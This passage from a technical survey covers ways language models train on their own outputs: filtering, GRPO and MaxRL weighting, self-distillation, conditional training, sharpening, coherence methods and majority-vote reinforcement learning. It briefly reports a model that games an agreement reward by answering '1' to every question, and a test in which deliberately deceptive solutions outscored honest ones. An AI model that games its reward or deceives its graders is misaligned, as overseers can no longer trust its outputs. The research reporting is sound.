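On new MATH problems, accuracy rose by 5.94% for the small PaLM 2 model and 6.34% for the large one. Three rounds took the large model to 41.9%, while a single round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%, so new samples from the improved model helped slightly more than extra samples from the old one. Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human ones, even when both sets had one solution to each of the same 5,000 or so questions. Singh and colleagues suggest that the model's solutions are closer to what it would write anyway, as expected of samples from R.

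Filtering reuses a fixed set of problems, which the model can memorise. On APPS, the second round lowered the test score while accuracy on the training problems kept rising. Filtering also discards every wrong attempt, so a problem that the model fails on all 32 attempts adds no training data.

### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards uses the same labels but updates the model continually. In a widely used version called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes a group of answers to a question, often 8 or 16, and a checker gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. Like SPIRAL, GRPO subtracts an average from each reward before updating the model, but it uses the group's average and also divides by the group's standard deviation.

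Many versions also penalise the model for moving away from Q, by β times the KL divergence. *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the best distribution under this penalty. It is proportional to Q(x)e^(r(x)/β), where r(x) is the reward. With rewards of 0 and 1, this multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β) without changing the proportions among correct answers or among wrong ones. If the pass rate is 30% and β is 0.5, the target pass rate is 76%. This target follows the formula for R, with V(correct) = 0.76. As β shrinks, it approaches Q restricted to correct answers.

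That describes one question at a time. A training set has thousands, and the methods differ in how much each question counts. Suppose two questions have pass rates of 0.5 and 0.01, and the model answers each of them 1,000 times. If the developer pools the correct answers, the pool holds about 500 for the first question and 10 for the second. The average correct answer to a question pushes the parameters along ∇ log p, and pooling multiplies that push by the pass rate:

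p × ∇ log p = ∇p

This is the gradient of the pass rate and also the first step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. If the training code instead averages over each question's correct answers separately, each question contributes ∇ log p, the gradient of the label's log-likelihood, and both questions count equally.

| Method | Weight on ∇ log p | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
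| Pooled correct samples, or REINFORCE | p | 0.50 | 0.01 | 50 |
| GRPO | √(p/(1−p)) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 10 |
| Average per question, 16 samples | 1 − (1−p)^16 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 6.7 |
| Average per question, 128 samples | 1 − (1−p)^128 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.4 |
| Exact label likelihood | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

ReST-EM's limit of ten solutions per problem partly fixes this. With 32 samples, it lowers the ratio in this example from 50 to about 31.

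*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* turns per-question averaging into a method, MaxRL, which changes one line of a standard implementation. MaxRL divides the sum over correct answers by the number of correct answers instead of the number of samples. A question with no correct answer among its N samples contributes nothing, so the weight is 1 − (1−p)^N, the chance of at least one success. In REINFORCE, extra samples only reduce noise in the gradient estimate, while in MaxRL they also bring the objective closer to the label likelihood. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates the MaxRL gradient as a sum of pass@k gradients, each divided by k, which shows that training rewards solving a question at least once in many attempts as well as solving it on the first.

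When trained on a million mazes, MaxRL with 16 samples per maze did better than GRPO with 128. When a small model trained for 50 passes over the same school mathematics problems, GRPO peaked after about 10 passes, while MaxRL started more slowly, overtook GRPO at around 30 and kept improving. On Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, MaxRL matched or beat GRPO's single-sample accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks. With a perfect checker to pick out correct answers, MaxRL was also 2.3 to 19.2 times more efficient at repeated sampling.

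Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, doubt that any one weighting is the right one. They show that REINFORCE maximises the average of p, filtering per question maximises roughly the average of log p, and GRPO maximises roughly the average of arcsin √p. All three increase with p, so a model flexible enough to fit every question separately ends up with all its probability on correct answers whichever one it maximises. They see no reason to prefer the other two to p itself, and they object that log p is an ordinary likelihood only when a question has a single correct answer. That objection seems avoidable, because if the label is "correct" rather than a particular text, log p is the label's log-likelihood even when many texts are correct. Their main point holds for perfect training, but the MaxRL experiments suggest that the weights matter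 a good deal for real models, which have limited capacity and training time.

The particular weakness of these methods is that the model learns little from each answer. Every word of a long solution gets the same training signal, even if the solution contains only one mistake, and GRPO gets no gradient from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong. With eight samples per group, that happens in fewer than 1% of groups at a pass rate of 0.5, but in 92% at 0.01 or 0.99. In a GRPO run reported in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), more than half the batches had no variation in reward within 100 steps.

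### Explanations written backwards from the answer

Developers can use a known answer to help generate solutions as well as to check them. STaR does this in a second step, called rationalisation, for problems the model fails. The developers add the correct answer to the prompt, and the model writes a solution that leads to it. They then delete the answer from the prompt and train on the solution as if the model had found it unaided. Even a problem with a pass rate of zero can yield training data this way.

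In rationalisation, the model sees the answer in its prompt and can work backwards from it. Singh and colleagues left rationalisation out of ReST-EM because this produced flawed solutions. Rationalisation would train towards R if the model treated the given answer as the one its own attempt would reach, because its solutions would then follow Q(x|y) by Bayes' rule.

Training a model on solutions it wrote with help can harm its reasoning, even when the solutions are correct. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, 100 problems that it usually failed. Without help, it was right 30% of the time, and its answers averaged 13,054 tokens, with 183 words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check". With a complete earlier solution in the prompt, it was right 98% of the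 time, and its answers averaged 1,873 tokens, with 9 such words.

They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct solutions of one kind or the other. The table shows the model's percentage accuracy on three mathematics tests.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.79 | 37.92 | 92.19 |
| Correct solutions written alone | 51.04 | 40.00 | 90.93 |
| Correct solutions written with a solution in the prompt | 20.21 | 12.71 | 65.52 |

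Every training example was correct, so labels on the final answers could not have distinguished the two sets. Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to the missing expressions of doubt, which help a model detect and abandon a bad line of reasoning. The guided solutions were also only about a sixth as long, and this comparison can't separate the effect of length from the effect of missing doubt. Either way, the model learned to write as if it had been given the answer when it hadn't. In Ortega and colleagues' box game, a learner similarly copies the confidence of an expert who can see where the prize is.

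### An informed copy as teacher

On-policy self-distillation tries to avoid this by having the uninformed model write the answer. It uses two copies of the same model, a student that has only the question and a teacher that also has extra information, such as a reference solution. The student writes an answer, and the teacher gives its own probabilities for the next token at each position in that answer. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's log-probability for each token minus the student's acts as the reward for that token.

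*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) illustrates this with a request for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. The model writes a correct function that includes n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." With that feedback in its prompt, the same model gives lower probabilities to a few tokens of the old answer and barely changes most of the others. This resembles counterfactual teaching, since the learner creates the situation and an informed teacher indicates what it would have done there. However, the teacher here is another copy of the model, so its advice is limited by how well it uses the feedback.

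The first results were better than GRPO's. Zhao and colleagues' method, OPSD, used reference solutions to competition problems. It raised Qwen3-1.7B's average on three mathematics contests from 37.1% to 43.4% at its best checkpoint, while GRPO reached 37.7%. For Qwen3-8B, OPSD raised the average from 61.8% to 64.8%, while GRPO reached 64.0%. OPSD used one answer of at most 1,024 tokens per question, whereas GRPO used eight of up to 16,000 tokens each. Hübotter and colleagues' method, SDPO, gives the teacher error messages from failed tests or a correct attempt from the same group. It scored 48.8% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, while GRPO scored 41.2%.

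Adhinarta and colleagues repeated both experiments with extra controls. Qwen3 models can reason at length before answering (thinking mode) or answer directly (direct mode). In OPSD the student writes in direct mode and the teacher uses thinking mode, so the teacher differs from the student in its mode as well as in seeing the reference solution. For the controls, they removed the reference solution from the teacher's prompt or replaced it with the solution to a different problem. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy in percent on the three contests.

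| Teacher's mode and context | Tested in thinking mode | Tested in direct mode |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 63.1 | 19.3 |
| Thinking, right solution | 65.0 | 33.1 |
| Thinking, no solution | 65.3 | 44.6 |
| Thinking, wrong problem's solution | 65.1 | 33.2 |
| Direct, right solution | 64.6 | 19.5 |
| Direct, no solution | 64.5 | 20.4 |
| Direct, wrong problem's solution | 64.9 | 19.1 |

The outside label, here the reference solution, made no useful difference. The large gains in direct mode came from the student learning to behave as though thinking mode were on, and its answers grew several times longer. Without the reference solution, the loop contains only the questions and the model, so most of OPSD's reported gain is not evidence for grounding.

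SDPO's result had a different weakness, because the original experiment measured accuracy on the same LiveCodeBench problems it trained on, with half of each problem's tests hidden during training. Adhinarta and colleagues instead held out half of the problems. SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 18.4 points on hidden tests for the training problems but lowered it by 2.5 on new problems, while GRPO raised it by 3.7 on new problems. Two other models lost 0.5 and 9.9 points on new problems with SDPO, and gained 4.9 and 2.6 with GRPO. Training with SDPO on questions from one science lowered average accuracy in the other domains by 7.1 to 16.6 points.

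They also compared the methods' gradients before training. On the Qwen3 models, the gradient of every version of OPSD pointed away from the direction that would most directly raise the pass rate on new mathematics problems. But training with some of these versions greatly improved direct-mode accuracy, so the initial gradient's direction is a poor guide to what a full training run will do.

### Reference solutions and critiques

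A teacher that is shown a reference solution may penalize correct steps that use a different method or notation. *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation* (Kara and Ersoy, 2026) tests an alternative. A larger model, QwQ-32B, reads the student's answer alongside the reference solution and writes a critique that copies the correct steps word for word, replaces the first wrong step and continues from there. The teacher's prompt contains this critique instead of the reference solution.

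They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 hard mathematics problems and tested it on 30 others, with 12 samples per problem.

| Training signal | Average accuracy | Majority answer correct | At least one of 12 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary reward (GRPO) | 19.72% | 26.67% | 76.67% |
| Reference solution | 30.56% | 43.33% | 86.67% |
| Step-by-step critique | 35.83% | 56.67% | 90.00% |

The critique beats the reference solution by one problem in the last column and by four in the majority column. Kara and Ersoy also used the same 30 problems to pick the best checkpoint for each number, which favours the method whose scores fluctuate most.

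Both self-distillation arms paired a thinking teacher with a direct-mode student, and no arm left out the reference solution. Adhinarta and colleagues' controls suggest that much of the larger gap, the 11 points between the binary reward and the reference solution, could come from the change of mode rather than from the solution itself.

The token-by-token results are more informative. With the critique, the teacher favoured the student's correct steps and sharply lowered the probability of the tokens around the error. With the reference solution, it disfavoured tokens almost everywhere, even in an answer that was entirely correct, though some of this, too, may reflect the teacher's mode. The critique worked this way only when it copied out the student's correct steps. When the critic wrote only that a step was correct, the teacher again disfavoured the student's tokens throughout.

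*A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) keeps GRPO's reward and adds the teacher's signal to it. On problems unlike the training ones, a teacher with a verified solution added 5.8 points to GRPO, and a critique added 5.5. Using both raised accuracy from 56.7% to 60.6%. When the student wrote the critiques itself, with the solution in its prompt, it reached 59.3%. A reference solution was about as useful as a critique in this setting, which counts against a general rule that critiques are better. Adhinarta and colleagues excluded methods that keep the reward, so the two papers don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that an informed copy works better when it is added to a checked reward than when it replaces one.

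Reference solutions may also be more useful for teaching a model to find errors than for teaching it to solve problems. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) trained a verifier that reads an attempt, accepts or rejects it, and explains what is wrong. The verifier learns from a teacher, which is the same model with the reference solution in its prompt, so the teacher only has to compare two solutions. The verifier also gets a reward for correct verdicts. After training, it works without the reference.

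They tested it on science questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in every initial attempt. A fresh single attempt was right 1.5% of the time. Repeated revision raised this to 2.1% with an untrained verifier and 21.0% with the trained one. In their mathematics experiments, simply fine-tuning the verifier on critiques written by the informed copy gave no gain, much as guided solutions had failed in Kim and colleagues' work.

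Wu and Raghunathan then trained the solver to revise its work using the verifier's feedback, with a reward for correct final answers. On hard mathematics problems, its accuracy on the first attempt, before any feedback, rose from 23.7% to 31.2%. Training the solver with its own feedback, produced without a reference solution, still raised this accuracy to 29.8%, so most of the gain came from practice in revising together with the reward for correct answers.

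The extra context doesn't have to come from outside the model. *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) lists kinds of context that researchers have tried, including solutions chosen by majority vote. Using these solutions makes the loop ungrounded unless an outside signal enters it some other way.

### Marking text as good or bad

The methods so far use labels to decide how training changes the model. Labels can also be added to the training text itself, which Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) called conditional training in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. A reward model, trained to predict human preferences, scores each sentence or line of the pretraining data. Segments that score above a threshold get a special "good" token in front, and the rest get a "bad" one. The language model then trains on everything in the usual way. When using the trained model, the developer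 puts the "good" token at the start of the prompt.

The average loss splits into one part for each label:

Σ_y P(y) × [average log-loss on text with label y, given the token for y]

A sufficiently flexible model can minimise each part separately, so it learns both P(x|good) and P(x|bad). The share of bad text affects how much data the model has for each distribution, but not what it should learn. Asking for "good" sets V(good) = 1 and gives the same distribution as filtering the data would, although the model has trained on all of it. Bad text can still teach grammar, facts and programming, and it shows the model what to avoid. The developer can also choose other values of V when using the model. For example, if a model were trained on village log entries marked "dry", "rain" or "snow", the developer could draw the marks at the weather station's frequencies, and the model's entries would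 follow R without further training.

An ordinary model has to guess the label from context. Suppose 10% of comments on a website are bad, and insults appear in 40% of bad comments and 1% of good ones. The model should put an insult in 4.9% of comments. If the previous comment by the same writer contained an insult, the chance that the writer is a bad commenter rises from 10% to 82%, and the chance of an insult in the next comment rises to 33%. If the label is given, and insults depend only on it, the chance stays at 1% whatever came before. *Steerable by Design* (2026) gives the general formula, in which f is the label:

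p(next token | text) = Σ_f p(next token | text, f) × p(f | text)

Conditioning on f removes the last factor, so whoever writes the text can no longer shift the model's probabilities for which kind of text it is.

Korbak and colleagues compared five training objectives for reducing offensive text, personal information and badly formatted code in a model's output. Conditional training offered the best trade-off between following preferences and general ability, and it matched ordinary pretraining on other tasks. Pretraining with human feedback also satisfied preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, which they describe as learning undesirable behaviour and then unlearning it.

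The method's particular weakness is that the model has become skilled at writing bad text, and the token for requesting it still exists. Developers can stop the model from producing that token, as Korbak's team did by setting its probability to zero, but anyone who controls the model can put the token in a prompt. Text without any token also becomes unfamiliar to the model, which *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) suggests is why conditional training did somewhat worse in a comparison that used unmarked text from GPT-3. Errors in the scores also limit what a request for "good" text can achieve. In the website example, the remaining 1% of insults are in comments that the reward model approved.

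More recent methods use more detailed labels. *Introspective X Training* (2026) puts one of five quality ratings or a full written critique in front of each document at every stage of training, using ordinary words instead of special tokens. A critique can include the reasons a document is poor, but a user who wants a good document must first decide what its critique should contain. *Steerable by Design* replaces the two tokens with a large vocabulary of features computed from a neural network's internal activity. A separate encoder supplies these features, so nothing written in the prompt can change them directly. In normal use, the model predicts the features from the text so far, so they are an outside signal only when someone else sets them.

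## Can a model improve without outside labels?

Some loops without outside labels have produced large gains. *Unsupervised Elicitation* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues) trained a chat assistant from the base version of Anthropic's Haiku 3.5 with no human supervision, and it outperformed a similar assistant trained with human supervision. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) trained a mathematics model on its own most frequent answers and roughly doubled its accuracy on competition problems outside the training set.

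The data-processing inequality implies that self-training can't create information that the model lacks. But a model's samples may not make good use of the information it has. The model may recognise a good answer that it rarely writes, or its answers to some questions may be evidence against its usual answer to another. A procedure that turns this information into training targets can improve the model's ordinary output.

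### Sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) defines *sharpening* as any process that moves probability towards outputs the model itself scores highly. The score, or self-reward, can be the model's confidence in an output or the grade it gives when asked to judge it. The paper's theorems use the simplest choice, the log-probability of the complete output, log Q(x).

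A model can gain from learning its own most probable output because that output can be hard to find. Suppose a model begins an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A it chooses evenly among three continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 0.2. After B it picks the same continuation nine times in ten, which gives that answer a probability of 0.36. Greedy decoding, which chooses the most probable word at each step, starts with A and so misses the most probable answer. Finding that answer is NP-hard in the worst case, although computing the probability of a given answer is easy. Once one output has more than half of the probability, greedy decoding always finds it.

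A developer can sharpen a model by sampling N outputs per prompt, keeping the most probable one and fine-tuning on it. In reinforcement learning with log Q(x) as the reward and a KL penalty of strength β, the target distribution is proportional to Q(x)^(1+1/β). At β = 1 this squares the probabilities, the same operation that nearly eliminated snow from the mountain village's log.

These methods also need coverage, which here means that the model must give enough probability to its most probable output, x*. Huang and colleagues measure coverage by the average of 1/Q(x*) over prompts, which is 100 if x* always has a probability of 1%. They prove that, for some classes of model, any method that only samples outputs and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows nearly in proportion to this average. Best-of-N filtering needs close to that minimum. Reinforcement learning that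 actively explores can avoid the dependence on coverage, but the guarantee requires x* to be clearly more probable than the next most probable output.

These guarantees all concern reaching the most probable output, not whether that output is correct. Huang and colleagues tested the link between probability and correctness with seven models on six sets of questions, taking the most probable of 50 samples for each question. This was more accurate than greedy decoding in 24 of the 42 cases and less accurate in the other 18. Relative to their greedy scores, Mistral-7B improved by 26% on competition mathematics and Llama-3.2-3B got 15% worse on biology. In further experiments, fine-tuning on the selected outputs preserved part of the gain. So high probability is some evidence of correctness, but the strength of that evidence varies a great deal by model and subject.

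### The generation-verification gap

Many loops instead prompt the model to check its own answers. *Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measures, before any training, how much this check could help. The *generation-verification gap* is the accuracy of the model's outputs after filtering or reweighting them by the scores from the check, minus their accuracy before. In the paper's example, a model answers a question about babysitting pay five times and gets it right three times. It then checks the five answers and accepts three, two of which are right. Accuracy rises from 60% to 66.7%, a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

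For a single question, we can work out when the gap is positive. Let p be the pass rate, and let the verifier accept right answers at rate a and wrong answers at rate b. After filtering, accuracy is

pa / [pa + (1 − p)b]

which means that the filter multiplies the odds of a right answer by a/b. In the example, a/b is (2/3)/(1/2) = 4/3, and the odds go from 3:2 to 2:1. A verifier that accepts half of all wrong answers still helps if it accepts right ones more often than that. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the distance from perfect accuracy. Here it is 6.7/40, or about 17%.

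They sampled 128 answers per question from base models in several families. With nearly every checking method, the smallest models had no positive gap on school and competition mathematics, although they solved some of the problems. When models wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, the relative gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. The table shows the absolute gap, in percentage points, for two Qwen-2 models on the school problems in GSM8K.

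| Model that wrote the answers | Checked by the 0.5B model | Checked by the 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.64 | 21.60 |
| 72B | −3.09 | 2.28 |

Both models gained little from checking their own answers. The large gain came when a verifier with far more knowledge checked the small model's answers, and that verifier is an outside source for the small model.

The gap also depends on the task. Qwen-2 models of different sizes answered between 7% and 41% of trivia questions correctly, but every gap was below one point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either learned the fact in training or didn't, so checking adds nothing. On small Sudoku puzzles, where checking a grid is much easier than filling one in, filtering raised the 72B model's accuracy from 9% to 26%. The smaller Qwen-2 models had gaps near zero because they couldn't carry out even this easier check.

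Training on the filtered answers shrinks the gap. When Song and colleagues ran the loop on Qwen-1.5 models, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same rate for every model size. Meanwhile, pass@k rose for small k and fell for large k. The researchers suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare correct answers, so the training made them stop producing those answers.

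### Coherence across questions

A model's answers to other questions can also serve as a check. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the method of Wen and colleagues, searches for a set of labels in which each label is easy for the model to predict from all the others. Suppose the task is to mark solutions to mathematics problems as right or wrong. The large-scale version in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) works as follows:

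1. The base model labels every example. A program then resolves contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem that are both marked right, by choosing the most probable consistent labels.
2. The program splits the examples at random into several parts, keeping examples that could contradict each other together.
3. For each part, a copy of the model trains on the labels of the other parts and then relabels this one. The program again resolves any contradictions.
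4. The model trains on the merged labels, and the process repeats from step 2.

Models trained on ICM's labels did about as well as models trained on true or human labels at three tasks: spotting common misconceptions, checking school mathematics solutions and judging which responses are more helpful. This is probably the best evidence that a model can improve without outside labels. All three tasks involve choosing between a few options, and the base model had already been trained on a lot of human text about what is true, valid and helpful.

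Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, offer a theory of why such methods work. They define the coherence of a list of answers as

χ = log₂ p(y₁) + log₂ p(y₂ | y₁) + … + log₂ p(yₙ | y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

This is the log-probability of the whole list, and −χ is the number of bits needed to write it down using the model as a code. (ICM instead predicts each answer from all the others, which takes more compute.) Qiu and colleagues illustrate the idea with sauces. A model assigns mustard a probability of 0.35 for burgers and mayonnaise 0.30. For fries, it favours ketchup over mayonnaise by the same margin. But people who like mayonnaise on one usually like it on the other, so the pair "mayonnaise, mayonnaise" has a probability of 0.30, and "mustard, ketchup" only 0.175. The most coherent pair therefore includes neither of the individual favourites.

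The algorithm repeatedly picks a question and has the model answer it again, with the current answers to the other questions included in the prompt. Debate between two copies of a model is a special case of this algorithm with two "questions", the argument for a claim and the argument against it.

What does the theory assume about the pretrained model? The accuracy guarantee applies when a developer has true labels for N randomly chosen questions and selects the answer list with the best training accuracy minus a penalty for low coherence. With probability at least 1 − δ, accuracy over all the questions is then at least

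1 − √{[2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)] / N}, where G = −2χ(true answers) + log₂ e

If the full list of true answers takes 100 bits to encode under the pretrained model, 10,000 labels guarantee an accuracy of 80% at δ = 0.05. If the list takes 1,000 bits, the guarantee drops to 37%. A high guarantee therefore requires a pretrained model that already predicts the true answers well. The definition also assumes that χ does not depend on the order of the questions, which is only approximately true of language models.

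This guarantee uses outside labels. Qiu and colleagues only conjecture, based on a heuristic argument, that optimising coherence alone, starting from a trained model, achieves the same thing under suitable conditions. They state that the supervision in these methods is already present in the pretrained model.

One objection is that false beliefs can also be coherent. A model's other answers can expose scattered errors, but when it applies a misconception consistently, its wrong answers are easy to predict from one another. Qiu and colleagues reply that pretraining makes most coherent falsehoods improbable from the start. They leave open whether this is enough to single out the truth.

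The experiments are encouraging but small. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered sets of 100 GSM8K questions for 40 rounds, with its current answers as examples in the prompt. Average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6% on these questions and from roughly 30% to 40% on separate test questions. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but finding that round requires the answer key. Some early runs collapsed, so the researchers generated half of the new answers with the original prompt. The model's published score on GSM8K is 44.4% under different prompting, so the loop may mostly have recovered an ability that the initial prompt did not bring out.

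In another test, GPT-5 wrote honest and deliberately deceptive solutions to hard mathematics problems, and Qwen3-0.6B scored them. When it scored solutions individually, the smaller model assigned higher probability to the deceptive ones. But honest solutions to related problems predicted one another better than deceptive ones did, so coherence across solutions provided evidence that the individual scores missed. Deceptive solutions written on request may be easier to detect than deception that arises in training.

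Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) built datasets to test methods of this kind against three realistic difficulties, including on tasks that people can't supervise. They also tried combining several predictors, and combining unsupervised methods with training on easier labelled tasks. Some combinations did better, but no technique performed reliably on all three difficulties.

A more limited form of coherence has an exact guarantee and needs no answer labels. In *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement*, Mohri, Schneider and Wu (2025) require a model to give the same distribution of answers to inputs that mean the same thing, and they move the model to the nearest distribution that meets this requirement. If the true distribution also meets it, the move can't increase the model's divergence from the truth. This follows from the same right-angled-triangle argument that applies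 to outside labels.

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.9 and to an equally common paraphrase with probability 0.4. The nearest consistent model in KL divergence answers "yes" to both with probability 0.71 (the geometric means of the two probabilities for "yes" and for "no", rescaled to add up to one). This lowers the average log-loss by 0.17 nats whichever answer is right, from 0.51 to 0.34 if it is "yes" and from 1.41 to 1.24 if it is "no", so nobody needs to know the answer. Accuracy can still fall. If the answer is "no", the chance that a sampled answer is right drops from 35% to 29%.

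This method relies on the outside knowledge that the two questions are equivalent. If the paired questions have different answers, the theorem no longer guarantees an improvement, though Mohri and colleagues show that small violations of equivalence do no harm under further conditions.

### Training on the majority vote

Majority voting can raise accuracy even when a model's confidence is exactly right. Suppose that on each of many questions a model gives one answer a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and that its top answer is right 60% of the time. A single sample is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52%. If majority voting made the model always give its top answer, accuracy would rise by eight percentage points to 60% without any labels. But on the other 40% of questions, the probability of the right answer would fall from 0.4 to zero.

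Suppose two prompts have pass rates of 0.6 and 0.3, and each has only one possible wrong answer. The table shows the probability of the right answer as training pushes the model towards the answers it already gives most often.

| Stage | First prompt | Second prompt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Probabilities squared and rescaled | 0.69 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| Fifth power, rescaled | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.45 |
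| Complete majority training | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| True labels, one exact round | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Mean accuracy first falls, then recovers, and ends five points above where it started. But the model no longer produces the right answer to the second prompt, so if the developer later buys the true answers and filters the model's samples, none for that prompt will pass. Had the developer filtered before majority training, eight samples would have included a right answer to that prompt 94% of the time. By the gain formula, complete majority training gains 0.51 nats on the first prompt and negative infinity on the second. A real network would still give the right answer a tiny probability, but probably too small for it to appear in a few samples.

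Shafayat and colleagues ran this kind of loop with reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In each step, the model wrote 32 answers to each of 16 problems, and each answer that matched the most common one for its problem got a reward of 1. They used three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 from past AIME contests (a US competition for strong school students), and 17,398 mostly harder problems from the DAPO dataset. They tested the model on the 2024 and 2025 AIME contests and on problems from the easier AMC.

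At first, the model improved about as fast as one trained on true answers. It also reached about the same peak on the MATH and AIME training sets. On DAPO, it peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps, at about 75% of the final performance of the model trained on true answers. Its accuracy then collapsed, while the model trained on true answers kept improving. After 1,200 steps it answered every problem with a few meaningless tokens and the number 1. Training for more than two passes over MATH also led to collapse. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was stable on MATH, gave mixed results on AIME and collapsed on DAPO.

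The two-prompt calculation doesn't predict this, because it treats each prompt separately. A network uses the same parameters for every prompt, and the reward depends only on whether the samples agree. A model that always answers "1" therefore gets the maximum reward, whatever the question. In the DAPO run, the reward jumped just as accuracy fell, and the model moved sharply away from its starting distribution. When the researchers trained on only the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the model settled on one answer per problem and kept its accuracy, much as in the two-prompt case. They suspect that with so few problems the model soon has nothing left to learn from the reward, whereas a steady supply of new problems keeps pushing it towards giving the same answer to every problem.

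Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *Fixed labels.* They computed the majority answers once, with the starting model, and stored them. Always answering "1" then earns a reward only where the stored answer is 1. Training became much more stable and performed about as well as with continually updated labels. The stored mistakes remain mistakes, though, and the labels still come from the model itself.
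- *Early stopping.* True answers to 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, were enough to find a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test. This puts outside labels back into the loop, though it needs very few.
- *Easier problems.* They trained on the third of DAPO where the starting model's majority was largest, which requires no true answers. Three passes over this subset caused no collapse, and accuracy came close to that of training with true answers on the full set. Longer training might still cause a collapse.

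Other stabilised loops also rely on some outside information. *TraPO* anchors its self-made rewards with a small set of true answers, and Wang and colleagues stopped their loop early and then added outside data.

### Training on altered samples

Ordinary generation settings can sharpen a model without any vote. Lowering the temperature makes likely words likelier at each step, so a model trained on its own low-temperature samples has a more concentrated distribution to copy. Goyal and Yadav (2026), in *When Should Self-Training Be Reversed?*, analyse a simpler version in which the sampler raises the probability of every complete output to a power α > 1 and rescales. They prove that the gradient of the training loss is then

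[(α − 1)/α] × ∇H_α(Q)

where H_α is the Rényi entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Each training step follows this gradient downhill and so makes the model less spread out. At α = 1 the gradient is zero, as it is for exact copying.

A method called Neon does the opposite. It briefly trains an image generator on its own samples, which moves its parameters from θ to θ_self, and then steps away from the result:

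θ_new = θ − w(θ_self − θ), with w > 0

Neon can improve generated images without more real data. The original explanation was that samplers favour the most probable outputs and self-training reinforces this bias, so reversing the self-training step corrects it. Goyal and Yadav found a gap in this argument: the sampler's bias determines the direction in which self-training moves the model, but not whether the true distribution lies in that direction or the opposite one.

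In the town where 80% of days are wet, a model might give "wet" a probability of 0.6. A sampler that squares the model's probabilities then writes wet entries 69% of the time, so self-training moves the model towards the truth and reversing the step moves it away. If the model gives "wet" 0.9, the sampler writes wet entries 99% of the time, so self-training moves the model away from the truth and reversal helps. In general, with α = 2, a small reversal improves the model when real data have a lower average probability under the model than its own samples do, and checking this requires real data.

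Reversal can also improve the samples while making the model worse. Suppose 80% of entries should be wet and the model gives "wet" a probability of 0.75. The squaring sampler then writes wet entries 90% of the time. If reversal lowers the model's probability to 0.67, the sampler writes them 80% of the time, which is correct. But the model's own probability is now further from the true rate, because it has shifted to offset the sampler's distortion. An undistorted sampler would give worse results than before.

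Goyal and Yadav saw both effects in small diffusion models, the type of model behind many image generators. They trained 30 models to be too narrow and 30 to be too wide, then applied the same reversal to all of them, which improved every narrow model and worsened every wide one. In a second experiment, they used a sampler that exaggerated the model's preferences by a factor of 1.1. Reversal improved the samples from all 30 models in each of four settings, but in 16 or 17 of the 30 it significantly worsened the output of a more accurate sampler, which is the best available guide to the model itself. In a third test, reversal helped every model when the sampler took 10 steps and harmed every model when it took 980.

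In one case, a developer has good reason to expect reversal to correct the model. A Gaussian distribution fitted to data with many dimensions, and not many more observations than dimensions, is systematically too narrow in some directions. Goyal and Yadav prove that widening such a fit improves it with a probability that approaches one. The developer has to know how the model was fitted to expect this improvement, because the model's samples alone would not show that the fit is too narrow.

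### When a self-made label is closer to the truth

Every loop in this section trains on a transformation of the model's own distribution Q, such as squared probabilities, the majority answer, the answers that pass the model's own check, or the average over paraphrases. If T(Q) is the resulting distribution, the gain formula applies with V = T(Q), and the model improves exactly when T(Q) is closer to the truth than Q is. Exact copying is the case T(Q) = Q, where the gain is zero, so the identity result doesn't contradict the successful experiments.

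For slight sharpening, we can find the condition for improvement directly. Raising the probabilities to the power 1 + ε, for small ε, changes the log-probability of the right answer by about

ε × [H(Q) − (−ln Q(right answer))]

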